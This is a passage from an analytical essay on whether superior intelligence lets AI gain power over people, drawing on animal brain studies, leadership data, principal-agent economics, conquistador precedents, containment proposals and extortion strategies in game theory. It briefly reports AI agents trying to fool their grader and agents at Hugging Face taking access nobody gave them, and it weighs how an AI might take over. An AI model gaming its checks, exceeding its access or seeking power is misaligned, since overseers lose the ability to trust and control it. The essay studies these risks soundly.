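The cultural account weakens the gorilla argument when it is applied to a single very clever machine, because a very clever human alone in a forest with no tools does not control gorillas.

It does much less to weaken an argument about large numbers of AIs. A language model starts out with much of what people have written down. Copying a trained model loses nothing, so α is zero and no skill need ever decay. Other systems can learn of one system's discovery as fast as they can read a file. Hinton has argued since 2023 that this ability to share is a major advantage of digital minds over human ones, and Turing suggested in 1951 that machines could sharpen their wits on each other. Henrich's Geniuses do badly only because they each have a single friend. If they had ten, by the same arithmetic more than 90% of them would have the invention two generations after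 the first inventors, whereas the Butterflies would take five. AIs could plausibly be both more inventive than people and better connected.

In Henrich's second formula, all the progress comes from β, the variation between copies, so when β is zero, a population of ten thousand improves no faster than a population of one. Running 10,000 agents on a mathematical problem, as OpenAI did, helps only to the extent that the agents try different approaches, and copies of one model tend to miss the same things. Developers can counter this by giving agents different instructions or training, so the similarity between copies limits the advantage of numbers without removing it.

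Unlike gorillas, which cannot learn from human know-how, people can use an AI's discoveries as long as somebody can understand them or at least use the resulting tools. While that lasts, the gap in power between people and AI will grow more slowly.

### What a bigger brain does for an animal

Humans are only one species, so it is hard to tell from them alone what intelligence does. Comparisons across hundreds of species help, although they have to use brain size as a stand-in for intelligence.

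*Brain Size Predicts the Success of Mammal Species Introduced into Novel Environments* (Sol, Bacher and colleagues, 2008) covers more than 400 cases in which people released mammals, from 66 species, in places where those species did not live. About three-quarters of the attempts led to a lasting population. Species with large brains for their body size succeeded more often, even after the researchers accounted for how many animals people released and how many habitats the species used. There was stronger evidence that the number of animals released mattered.

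*Big brains, enhanced cognition, and response of birds to novel environments* (Sol, Duncan and colleagues, 2005) had already found the same pattern in more than 600 introductions of birds. *Smart Moves* extends it to amphibians and reptiles, except in Australasia, where the smaller-brained species did better. But *Patterns and Factors Influencing Parrot Success* found that brain size made no detectable difference among parrots in the United States, and that only how long ago a species had arrived predicted its success.

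These are studies of survival. A squirrel population that lasts in a new country has not taken control of anything.

Large brains do not protect mammals from people either. Gonzalez-Voyer, González-Suárez and colleagues (2016), in *Larger brain size indirectly increases vulnerability to extinction in mammals*, compared 474 species using path analysis, which separates a trait's direct effects from those that run through other traits. They found no direct effect of brain size on extinction risk across mammals as a whole. But species with larger brains relative to their bodies have longer pregnancies and wean their young later, and both traits are associated with higher risk. A population that breeds slowly cannot replace the animals that hunters kill. Among primates, larger brains were also directly associated with higher risk, for reasons the study leaves open.

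In earlier extinctions, however, larger brains seem to have helped mammals survive. *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction* (Dembitzer, Castiglione and colleagues, 2022) compared 291 living species with 50 that died out between about 115,000 and 500 years ago. The survivors had brains 53% larger than extinct species of similar size after adjusting for the order of mammals each belonged to, and 14% larger after adjusting for the full family tree. Eric Abelson found that large brains had helped most carnivores avoid extinction over the past 40 million years, but that they are a disadvantage for mammals today. In UT Austin's *A Big Brain Was a Good Thing for Ancient Carnivores*, he suggests that humans have changed what drives species extinct. This is plausible but cannot be the whole explanation, because human hunters probably caused many of the extinctions in the 2022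 study.

Part of the trouble may be the use of brain size to measure cognition. Healy (2022), in *Adding the neuro to cognition*, calls whole-brain size a very crude measure at best, since much of the brain deals with things like hormones and movement. Birds that hide food and find it months later have a larger hippocampus, a region involved in memory. Some of them remember locations for longer than other birds do, but that does not make them cleverer in general.

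Some correction for body size seems necessary, because elephants and whales have larger brains than humans, but it creates a further problem. Capuchin monkeys have larger brains for their size than gorillas, and *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* notes that their abilities do not match this ranking. Across species, scores for self-control and general cognitive ability correlate with absolute brain size, according to *The evolution of quantitative sensitivity*. Yet in the study by Sol and colleagues, relative but not absolute brain size predicted which introduced mammals survived, so it is risky to read their result as showing that intelligence helps animals settle in new places. *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* describes neuron counts as noisy predictors too.

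Even a perfect measure would be only a partial guide to AI. Big brains endanger mammals because they take so long to grow, which slows breeding, whereas a trained AI model has no such growth period. If greater intelligence makes animals more flexible in new surroundings, AI could get that benefit without the slow breeding.

### Which animals are the right comparison?

Some critics of the gorilla argument object that gorillas are one species among millions, and that very unequal species usually get along without disaster. Sometimes both benefit. Ethiopian wolves catch rodents among herds of gelada monkeys and leave the young monkeys alone, and people protect bees because bees pollinate crops. Sometimes the stronger party finds it easier to keep away, as a diver does with jellyfish. Most often it ignores the weaker one, as people do with the great majority of plankton species. On this view,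 catastrophe is rare and there is no special reason to expect it from AI. A more capable AI could destroy people more easily, but it could also avoid them or trade with them more easily, so we cannot infer from its capability which it would choose.

That last step is correct, but the claim that catastrophe is rare is much weaker.

Humans have done much of their damage to other species, including wild gorillas, through indifference. The critics accept that a powerful party can destroy a weaker one by accident, but they count indifference as a peaceful relation, which makes the record look better than it is.

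The animals alive today are also a biased sample, because the ones that fared worst are gone. Among the species that Dembitzer and colleagues studied, the largest extinct relative of the kangaroos weighed about a tonne, while the largest living one weighs 45 kg. The largest extinct ground sloth weighed about 4.6 tonnes, and its largest living relative in the study, the giant anteater, weighs 24 kg. Researchers still disagree about how much hunting and climate each contributed to these extinctions. But hunters clearly wiped out Steller's sea cow, a huge relative of the manatee, within 30 years of its discovery in 1741.

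Counting extinctions also misses most of the harm. About 2% of marine mammal species have died out since the 1850s, but Greenspoon and colleagues estimate that the total weight of marine mammals has fallen by about 70%. A comparable loss among humans would mean billions of deaths but would not count as an extinction.

Orangutans have fared worse than plankton under humans mostly because their needs overlap more with what people want. Farmers want the land under the orangutans' forests, but few people want anything that most plankton use. The relevant comparison for AI is therefore with species that need the same things as the stronger party, rather than with the average over all species. Large land animals in that position have fared badly. Humans need land, water and energy, and AI systems already use all three. The critics suggest that an AI devoted to mastering Go would leave people alone.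 It might if it sought few resources, but more computing power would nearly always help it play a little better, and computers need electricity. How much an AI would take depends on its goals, and we cannot infer those from how humans have treated other species.

The record of human dominance over other species is also a limited guide to AI because people build AI systems, whereas gorillas did not design humans. Dogs are a closer match, since people bred wolves into animals that want human company, but the breeders were more intelligent than the wolves. No species has bred another into something more intelligent than itself, so there is no precedent to show whether people could do with AI what they did with dogs.

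## How far intelligence brings power in human societies

Less intelligent people often direct more intelligent ones. Hospital managers tell surgeons when they can operate, and the physicists who built the atomic bomb did not decide where to drop it. We can learn from human societies how much intelligence matters compared with money, office and the loyalty of people with weapons, but not what a vast gap in intelligence would do, because people differ from one another far less than they differ from gorillas.

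### Power that other people grant

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel once defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) concedes that this definition would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived.

Patel argues that a more intelligent AI need not be a more powerful one. An American president is powerful because hundreds of millions of people accept the government's authority, and reasoning ability has little to do with that. Developers make AI more intelligent mainly by training it on valuable tasks such as coding, and skill at coding does not lead people to accept anyone's authority.

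The definition can still work if an agent's success is averaged over a huge range of environments. In a forum exchange, *“Intelligence” vs. other capabilities and resources*, one participant defends a measure of this kind, devised by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. It does not count wealth as intelligence, because any money the agent has exists in only one of the environments. Stalin in a randomly chosen village, for example, would have his skills but no secret police.

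Patel's premise about training is weaker, because AI systems also learn from text full of politics and salesmanship. A comment under the essay imagines an AI with a physicist's understanding, a politician's feel for people and thousands of copies working together. Patel accepts that an AI could have a politician's skills, but it would still need people to go along with it.

Grace similarly argues that people need permission to use what society has built up, which they get through jobs, money, legal rights and reputation. Someone twice as clever as everyone else does not get a phone that is twice as good. An AI starts without a vote or a bank account, and its owners collect what it earns. One very clever AI would also not quickly build better technology of its own. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the twentieth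 century's great mathematicians.

Grace also distinguishes two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that whoever has more control now will tend to get even more. The second is that the more intelligent party will gain power even if its rival starts with most of the money and weapons. AI starts with very little control, so the warnings depend on the second claim, and Grace knows of no reason to believe it.

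This argument is strongest against a single AI that is somewhat more capable than a person. Grace accepts that AIs with the combined ability of a million human civilisations probably could take over. The 10,000 agents that OpenAI ran on one problem in 2026 were already more like a research institute than a lone genius. People are also giving AI more permissions, and many now let it answer their emails and texts without checking the replies, according to the 2026 essay *AI is Not Normal Technology*.

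### The test scores of leaders

If intelligence reliably brought power, the people at the top of a society would be its most intelligent members. Sweden has data to check this, because for decades its army gave nearly every man an intelligence test at about the age of 18. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) compares the scores of men born between 1951 and 1980 with what they went on to do. The typical mayor scored 0.68 standard deviations above the average man, ahead of roughly 75% of men, and the typical member of parliament scored about 0.84 above, ahead of roughly 80%. Politicians also outscored their own brothers, so family background alone does not explain how they reached office.

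The table gives average scores, on the army's scale of 1 to 9, for men in some of the occupations that Dal Bó and colleagues compared.

| Occupation | Cognitive score | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Mayors | 6.2 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 1,926 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 568 |
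| Academic economists | 7.0 | 530 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 640 |

Doctors score higher on intelligence tests, on average, than people in leadership positions, including the heads of the largest companies, who earn three times as much as doctors do. Leaders stood out for other traits. Army psychologists also interviewed conscripts and gave them a leadership rating based on traits such as social maturity and emotional stability. Mayors scored about 0.7 standard deviations above average on this rating, while academic economists had some of the lowest scores among the elite occupations.

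Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, in *Are CEOs born leaders?* (2018), used the same army tests to study 1.3 million men, of whom 26,000 had run companies. The median head of a large company was in the top 17% for cognitive ability and in the top 5% on a combination of cognitive ability, the psychologists' rating and height. But among men with a better combination than his, managers who did not run a large company during the seven years of the study outnumbered heads of large companies by more than a hundred to one. The three traits explained only about a tenth of the extra pay that heads of large companies received.

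The same data can make intelligence look quite important. About 17% of the heads of large companies came from the top 4% of men on the cognitive test, so a man in that group was about five times as likely as other men to run one. Some of the cleverest men may also have turned down the chance. Science Norway reports that Knüpfer and his colleagues suspect many of them think the pressure and uncertainty are not worth the money. An AI that a company had trained to be an executive would presumably accept the job.

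Studies of leadership in general also find a modest relation. In 2004, Timothy Judge and colleagues combined 151 samples and found a correlation of 0.27 between intelligence and leadership, after correcting for the narrow range of people in many of the samples. If both traits follow a bell curve, the more intelligent of two randomly chosen people is the better leader about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

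Very high intelligence may even count against a leader. John Antonakis and colleagues (2017) gave an intelligence test to 379 mid-level managers and asked the people around them to rate their leadership. The ratings, which reflected how managers came across rather than what they achieved, rose with IQ up to about 120 and then fell. One explanation is that people have trouble following someone who thinks very differently from them. An AI may not have this problem, since a chatbot can adapt its explanation of the same plan for a professor or a ten-year-old.

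The usual reply to these figures is that human intelligence varies within a narrow range, so they don't show what a much larger difference would do. Height does little to predict which professional basketball players score the most points, because they are all tall, but a toddler would still be too short to compete. Grace answers that the human range can be wide. In chess, about 2,000 rating points separate the best human players from the worst. With that gap, the weaker player would be expected to score about one point in 100,000 games. AI reached amateur level in the 1950s but did not beat the world champion in a match until 1997.

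That is a good argument against the view that AI must exceed the human range overnight. But the Swedish data are still a poor guide to superintelligence, because no conscript was ten standard deviations above the mean. The scores show that a moderate advantage in intelligence brings a moderate advantage in reaching the top of a stable, law-abiding country.

Intelligence may give groups a larger advantage than it gives individuals. Patel notes that IQ is only modestly related to individuals' incomes but strongly related to countries' outcomes, because clever people make their neighbours more productive. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete human ones in ordinary commercial ways, and thinks this is more likely than a single AI outthinking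 everybody.

### How owners and voters direct people who know more

Shareholders can dismiss a chief executive without understanding the business or outwitting anybody. They need enough votes, a court that will uphold the result, and staff who will take orders from the new executive instead of the old one. Voters remove a government in much the same way. A dismissal, like an off switch, deals with many kinds of bad behaviour at once.

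Economists call the person who gives the orders the principal and the person who carries them out the agent. Suppose an owner hires a manager for a project that succeeds with probability p if the manager works hard and q if the manager does not. Working hard costs the manager c, and the owner can see only whether the project succeeded. To make hard work worthwhile, the owner has to offer a bonus for success of at least c/(p − q). After subtracting the cost of the work, the manager then gains on average

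qc/(p − q)

If p is 80%, q is 40% and c is $20,000, the bonus is $50,000 and the manager's average gain is $20,000. If a cleverer manager raises p to 90% and leaves q at 40%, the manager's gain falls to $16,000, so the owner gets a better project and pays less for it. But if the cleverer manager can also make a neglected project look like a success 70% of the time, the gain rises to $70,000. Intelligence can make an agent easier or harder to direct, depending on whether it helps more with the work or with fooling the principal. The OpenAI agents that tried to fool their grader in 2026 were, in effect, trying to raise q.

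The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2019 that research on principals and agents gives little support to the fear that agents become much harder to direct as they get smarter. Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson's 2020 review of that research, *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, found that economists had rarely modelled agents far more intelligent than their principals, so the lack of a worrying result means little. The example above shows that a cleverer agent can easily be worse for its principal, although Hanson is right that nothing in the standard theory makes this inevitable.

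Carlier and Davidson also point out that these models usually assume somebody will enforce the contract. The manager in the example tries to earn the bonus and never considers emptying the company's bank account, because the police would intervene. In AD 193 the Praetorian Guard killed the Roman emperor Pertinax, whom it was supposed to protect, and sold the throne to the highest bidder. The guards did not need to be cleverer than the emperor, since nobody in Rome was strong enough to stop them. Laws that put people in charge of AI also depend on people who can enforce them, and they would be much less effective if AI systems ran the police and the army.

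### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

A few hundred foreigners have conquered an empire where nobody had reason to trust or defer to them, and critics who say that power comes from standing and trust have to explain how. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, gives three examples in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020). Hernán Cortés brought down the Aztec empire, Francisco Pizarro seized the ruler of the Incas, and Afonso de Albuquerque captured several of the most important ports on the Indian Ocean. Kokotajlo argues that each succeeded with somewhat better technology and a talent for strategy and diplomacy, and that an AI with a similar lead might do the same.

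| | Cortés in Mexico, 1519–21 | Pizarro in Peru, 1532–33 | Afonso in the Indian Ocean, 1507–15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| His own force | About 500 soldiers at first | 168 men when he captured Atahualpa | Several hundred to about 2,000 men |
| Weapons | Steel, horses, guns | Steel, horses, a few guns | Ships with heavy cannon |
| Disease | Smallpox struck the capital in 1520 | An epidemic had probably killed the previous emperor, which led to civil war | Little or no help |
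| Local allies | Tens of thousands of Tlaxcalans and others | Inca factions and subject peoples | The ruler of Cochin, and a local privateer at Goa |

Nothing suggests that the Spaniards and Portuguese were born more intelligent than the people they attacked. Disease mattered a great deal in the Americas, but Afonso won without it, so it cannot be the whole explanation. Allies mattered in all three cases. The Tlaxcalans had been fighting the Aztecs for generations, and without their help Cortés would almost certainly have lost. Cannon and cunning did not guarantee success, since Afonso failed to take Aden in 1513.

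Experience is the closest thing to intelligence in these stories. Pizarro knew that Cortés had taken the Aztec ruler hostage, and he did the same to Atahualpa, who had probably never heard of Mexico. Pizarro had learned this from other Spaniards, much as the Yandruwandha learned from one another how to prepare nardoo. An AI that had read every account of every coup would have that kind of advantage over most people. It could also find human allies with grievances of their own.

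The conquerors soon lost their power. The Spanish crown took the government of Mexico away from Cortés, and in 1515 the king of Portugal replaced Afonso with one of his rivals. Neither king could have beaten his commander in battle, and letters took months to arrive, but the kings' orders worked because the other Spaniards and Portuguese obeyed them. The Aztecs had institutions too, but Cortés's soldiers did not answer to them. Kokotajlo's cases therefore support the fear of AI most strongly where the AI can get what it needs without relying on anyone who would obey an order to stop it.

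### People with AI against AI alone

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, think that people can keep such orders effective. Their argument, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), runs roughly as follows:

1. What matters for the future is power, meaning the ability to modify one's environment.
2. Humans gained power through knowledge and technology, while their brains hardly changed.
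3. People can use AI as they used earlier technology, so AI will not be much more capable than people with AI.
4. Capable AI leads to a loss of control only if it also acquires a lot of power, and people can prevent that.

Many researchers who worry about superintelligence expect that nobody can stop a very capable AI from gaining power, so they try to make sure it will use that power well. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent it from gaining power. They recommend giving each system only the access its task requires, monitoring what it does and installing circuit breakers that halt it automatically. They also expect companies to do much of this for commercial reasons. In self-driving cars, for example, the cautious Waymo took the lead, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit.

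*AI is Not Normal Technology* raises a good objection to premise 3. If people with AI count as one unit, then every improvement in AI improves the unit, and the premise is true almost by definition, however little the people contribute. For years after 1997, teams of a human and a computer played better chess than a computer alone, but by about 2013 the human no longer helped. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that chess is unusual because it rewards speed, which matters little in most work. But they also say that if a human has to approve every action, the human tends to approve without really checking or the company loses out to a less careful rival, which seems much like what happened in chess.

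Premise 4 looks weaker since the break-in at Hugging Face, where AI agents got access that nobody had given them. Limits on access may still be useful, but developers have to build them to withstand a capable system that is trying to get past them.

Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, defend something like premise 3 in a different way. They distinguish short-term goals, such as designing a bridge that passes its load tests, from long-term ones, such as maximizing a company's value over ten years. They argue that the world is too chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead, so beyond some point extra intelligence helps little with long-term goals. An AI would therefore be an excellent engineer, but as a chief executive it would have little advantage over a human with AI engineers. A takeover is a long-term project, and the people resisting it would have the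 help of AI systems built for short-term goals.

The mathematics of chaos supports the part about prediction. If small errors in a forecast double every two days, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only about 20 days, the time it takes errors to double ten times. Each further 20 days would take another thousandfold improvement.

But doing well over ten years doesn't require predicting them. Suppose a company's better decisions let it gain 1% on an equally large rival every week. If it reinvested the gains, it would in principle be about 175 times the rival's size after ten years, and it would only need to look a week ahead each time. Barak and Edelman could answer that a human executive with short-term AI would get the same 1%. That is true if the executive doesn't slow the AI down or overrule its better decisions, but such interference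 was also the problem with the chess teams.

They also argued that long-term AI would be hard to train. If each step carries a 5% risk of a dead end, a system gets through ten steps about 60% of the time but a hundred steps only 0.6% of the time, so it rarely receives a reward to learn from. They wrote when GPT-3 was a leading model. Developers have since trained agents to do much longer tasks, partly by rewarding progress along the way. This obstacle has turned out to be smaller than it looked, although running a country for ten years is still very different from a long programming task.

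### Forecasting and persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor make two testable predictions. They expect that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think humans are already close to the best possible performance at both tasks.

The main test of forecasting is ForecastBench. Epoch AI explains that its questions concern events that have not happened yet, so no model can have learned the answers in training. ForecastBench uses the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens, while someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

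In 2025, GPT-4.5 scored 0.101 and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) scored 0.081, where lower is better, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* Early in 2026, the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put the gap between superforecasters and the best model at 0.017, or about a year of progress. By July, another post was headlined *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

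Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters last took part in 2024, so the models are being compared with an old result. Good Judgment has a commercial interest here because it sells superforecasters' work, but the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges the same weakness and planned a new round for autumn 2026.

People have done better in live contests. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professional forecasters beat the best bots on the forecasting site Metaculus in each of the four quarters from July 2024 to June 2025, though chance could explain one of those wins. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, which had about 50 questions, humans came first and second and a bot came third. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* calls this a statistical dead heat. So far the prediction stands, because bots have not outperformed the best people in these contests.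 If the models keep improving at their recent rate, it will probably fail within a year or so.

Some evidence suggests that forecasters are near a limit. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined 527 human and AI forecasters on ForecastBench and found none that clearly beat the market prices they had been shown. But a market price already combines what many people know, so it is hard to beat, and this result does not prove that nobody could.

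An AI that forecasts no more accurately than a person can still make much more money, because it can bet on hundreds of prediction markets a week, while a person may need hours for each one. One start-up founder told Astral Codex Ten that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. Another company's system took five minutes and $8 to estimate the chance of halving the number of colds by 2040. Its answer was 7%, within a human superforecaster's range of 5% to 10%.

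Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) arranged online debates in which people argued with either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had a few personal details about its opponent, it was the more persuasive debater 64% of the time, excluding ties. *AI is Not Normal Technology* treats this result as evidence that Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is already failing. But they limited their prediction to persuading people to act against their own interest, and people lose nothing by changing their minds about a debating topic.

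A study by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, also from 2025, comes closer. People took a quiz that paid them for correct answers while either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human who was paid for succeeding tried to influence them. Claude was better than the human persuaders at steering people towards wrong answers, which reduced their pay. This result is also consistent with the prediction, but only barely, because the sums were small, the people misled did not know they were acting against their interests, and the human persuaders were not trained negotiators or con artists.

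Barak and Edelman doubt that intelligence helps much with manipulation, because people are smarter than dogs and still struggle to talk one out of a bone. But a dog will usually give up the bone for a piece of chicken, and an AI with money could likewise pay people instead of persuading them. Where it did have to persuade, it could talk to millions of people at once, so it could gain more influence than the best human persuader even if it were no better at persuading each person.

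## When outwitting an opponent pays

Outwitting an opponent means gaining by modelling it better than it models you. A con artist, for example, can predict what the victim will believe, while the victim is wrong about what the con artist will do. An AI outwits people if it talks them out of their savings, but not if it simply pays them for a favour.

Behaviour that outwits one opponent can make an agent do badly in a population of opponents. Game theorists have worked this out in detail for one very simple game.

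### Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Suppose Ann and Bob swap closed bags every day. Each can hand over a full bag (cooperate) or an empty one (defect). If both cooperate, they score 3 points each, and if both defect, they score 1 each. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the other scores 0. On any single day, each scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. This is the prisoner's dilemma. When the same two people play it repeatedly, they can reward and punish each other. The best-known way to do this is tit-for-tat, which means cooperating on the first day and then copying the opponent's previous move.

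Game theorists generally assumed that no simple strategy could force an opponent to accept an unfair share. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that such strategies exist. In one of them, Ann looks only at what happened yesterday and then cooperates with these probabilities:

| Yesterday | Chance that Ann cooperates today |
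|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only Ann cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only Bob cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

Whatever Bob does, their average scores in the long run satisfy

Ann's score − 1 = 3 × (Bob's score − 1)

So Ann gains three times as much as Bob, measured from the 1 point that each would get if both always defected. Press and Dyson call the 3 an extortion factor.

Suppose Bob pays attention only to his own score and tries to raise it. If he always defects, Ann soon stops cooperating and they get 1 each. If he cooperates on a random half of the days, he averages 1.52 and she averages 2.56. If he always cooperates, the share of days on which Ann cooperates, c, settles where

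c = (11/13)c + (7/26)(1 − c)

which gives c = 7/11. Bob then scores 3 on 7/11 of the days and nothing on the others, an average of 1.91. Ann scores 3 on the same 7/11 of the days and 5 on the rest, an average of 3.73. Bob cannot do any better than this, so the harder he works at improving his own score, the more he gives Ann. Press and Dyson also simulated opponents who improved their play in small steps against an extortion factor of 5. Every one of them ended up giving the extortioner the maximum, although there is no proof that this always happens.

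Ann has outwitted Bob because she has a correct model of him and he has none of her. But once somebody has found the strategy, she needs very little intelligence to play it. She only has to know four numbers and remember the previous day. A longer memory would not help Bob. Press and Dyson prove that when one player remembers only the last round, the other can do just as well by remembering only the last round too.

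Bob's best hope is to realise that Ann might change her strategy, and to defect until she offers him better terms. While he defects, he loses 0.91 points a day and she loses 2.73. If she has fixed her strategy and "gone to lunch", as Press and Dyson put it, he loses those points without gaining anything. People seem to respond to whether their opponent might change strategy. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports laboratory experiments in which people played against computers. Extortion earned more than a generous strategy when the game was long and the players knew they faced a machine. More than half of the extortionate programs ended up averaging more than they would have from mutual cooperation.

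### Extortioners among their own kind

Ann's strategy never cooperates after both players have defected. If two people use it against each other, they will sooner or later defect on the same day, and neither will cooperate again. They therefore average 1 point each, as Adami and Hintze (2012) point out in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*.

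This limits how far extortion can spread. Imagine a population of people who always cooperate, plus a few extortioners like Ann, where everyone meets everyone and higher scores mean more offspring. If extortioners make up a share x of the population, the average scores are

extortioners: 3.73 − 2.73x

cooperators: 3 − 1.09x

At first the extortioners do better, so they spread. But then they meet each other more often, and their advantage is gone once they make up 4/9 of the population. By then the average score has fallen from 3 to about 2.5.

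Extortioners do much worse if the others play tit-for-tat, which keeps the two players' scores equal in the long run. Under Ann's strategy, the scores can be equal only if both players get 1. An extortioner therefore gets 1 from everybody, while tit-for-tat players get 1 from extortioners and 3 from each other, so the extortioners die out.

A strategy can even win every match and still go extinct. Adami and Hintze studied one, related to extortion, that holds any opponent to an average of exactly 2 points. They matched it with Pavlov, which repeats its last move after scoring 3 or 5 and switches after scoring 0 or 1. The controlling strategy beats Pavlov 2.45 to 2, but it also holds its own copies to 2, while two Pavlov players get 3 each. In Adami and Hintze's calculations, Pavlov took over even when it started as a tenth of the population.

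The controlling strategy could avoid this by recognising its own kind, cooperating with them and exploiting everyone else. It would then take over from players who always defect if it started with more than 20% of the population. If its opponents learned to do the same, it would need more than 69%. Adami and Hintze expect the advantage to be short-lived, because opponents can evolve to imitate the exploiters' signal. Copies of a single AI model might recognise each other more easily than animals do and be harder to imitate, so the advantage could last longer for them.

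The strategies that do best in large populations are generous. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, study players who always cooperate with a cooperator and punish defection only mildly, so that they never score more than their opponent. They are not pushovers, however. Say a defector's behaviour costs the generous player 1 point compared with mutual cooperation. For the generous strategy to be safe from replacement in a population of N players, the defector must lose at least

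(N + 1)/(2N − 1)

points as well. That is slightly over half a point when N is large. When Stewart and Plotkin let random new strategies appear in a simulated population, it spent over 100 times as long near these safe generous strategies as chance would predict.

When N is 2, the formula gives 1, so the defector must lose as much as its victim, which rules out generosity. Each player's only competitor is its opponent, so it gains as much from lowering the opponent's score as from raising its own. Extortion succeeds in very small populations, which matters for AI because a handful of companies or two rival countries may resemble a very small population more than a large one. Rewards for coming first have a similar effect. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, an experiment with human players, found that extortion is harder to stop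 when beating one's partner earns a bonus.

People and AI systems could also count as two separate populations that play mainly against each other. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, found that extortion does particularly well here, and that it benefits whichever population evolves more slowly. The faster-adapting population gives in first, as Bob did. On this model, people could have an advantage over AI because their institutions change slowly, provided the AI has nobody else to deal with.

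### Being right without being smart

Extortion fails in large populations because extortioners do badly against each other. *Evolution of Smart-n Players* (Stahl, 1991) models a more general question, whether natural selection favours players who are better at predicting others. Stahl hoped to justify the usual assumption in game theory that everyone is extremely intelligent.

Some players in the model are "dumb" and make the same choice every time. Smart-1 players know what the dumb players do and avoid any choice that could never be the best reply, whatever the rest of the population does. Smart-2 players can also predict the smart-1 players, smart-3 players can predict both, and so on. Each type then becomes more or less common according to its score.

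Stahl found that if the population's behaviour settles down, none of these levels dies out, and neither do the dumb players. In a country where everybody drives on the right, a driver who always keeps right does exactly as well as one who works out every morning which side the others will choose. In Stahl's words, "being right is just as good as being smart". If thinking also carries a disadvantage that grows with each level, the smartest players die out. In a later model by Mohlin (2009), evolution similarly leaves a mixture of fairly unsophisticated types. The liver fluke is a real case of being right without being smart.

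The weakness of this result is its assumption that everyone plays the same game for ever. Stahl accepts that smart players would probably beat players who made the same choice in many different games, but replies that a dumb player could inherit a separate rule for each game. With ten games and three choices in each, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible sets of rules, and evolution might well find a good one. With 100 games there are about 5 × 10⁴⁷, far too many to try. Stahl suggests that dumb players could get by with rules for broad categories of games. This is plausible if new games resemble old ones, but intelligence is most valuable when new games are unlike the old ones.

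### Commitment and ignorance

Ann could profit from going to lunch because Bob then could not change her mind. The economist Thomas Schelling argued more generally in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that in bargaining, the ability to bind oneself can be worth more than cleverness. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller would accept $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. He can now truthfully tell the seller that paying a higher price would leave him worse off than not buying. A brilliant seller will understand this and take the $16,000.

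Ignorance can work in the same way. Two hikers have to meet, and neither wants to climb the hill between them. If one radios that she is staying where she is and that her receiver is broken, the other has to climb it, even if he is much cleverer than she is, because she can't hear his arguments.

This works only if the other side learns of the commitment in time, believes it and has not already made its own. If Bob had committed to tit-for-tat before Ann chose her strategy, extortion would have earned her 1 point a day and cooperation 3. *Outlearning extortioners* similarly argues that unbending strategies can push an extortioner towards fairness. But if both sides commit to harsh terms, both lose, as two extortioners do. A more intelligent party may be better at seeing when to commit first and at getting out of its commitments later. But a buyer with a solid contract and a court that will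 enforce it does not need to be the cleverer negotiator.

### Chess without a rook

Skill can also make up for having fewer resources, and chess gives a way to measure by how much. Leela Chess Zero, a free chess program far stronger than any human, has special versions that start the game with pieces missing. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes a November 2025 event in which 17 players, from good club players to an international master, each started a rook ahead of Leela. They had 90 minutes for the game plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela played at blitz speed (very fast chess) against up to 12 of them at once. The event offered prize money for wins and draws.

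| Leela's handicap | Time for the human | Opponents | Leela's wins, draws and losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | Players with an average rating of 2166 | 18, 8, 5 |
| A rook | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move, in most games | Top-50 grandmasters with an average rating of 2714 | 39, 11, 9 |
| Two knights | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | Mostly players aged 12 or 13 | 1, 3, 1 |

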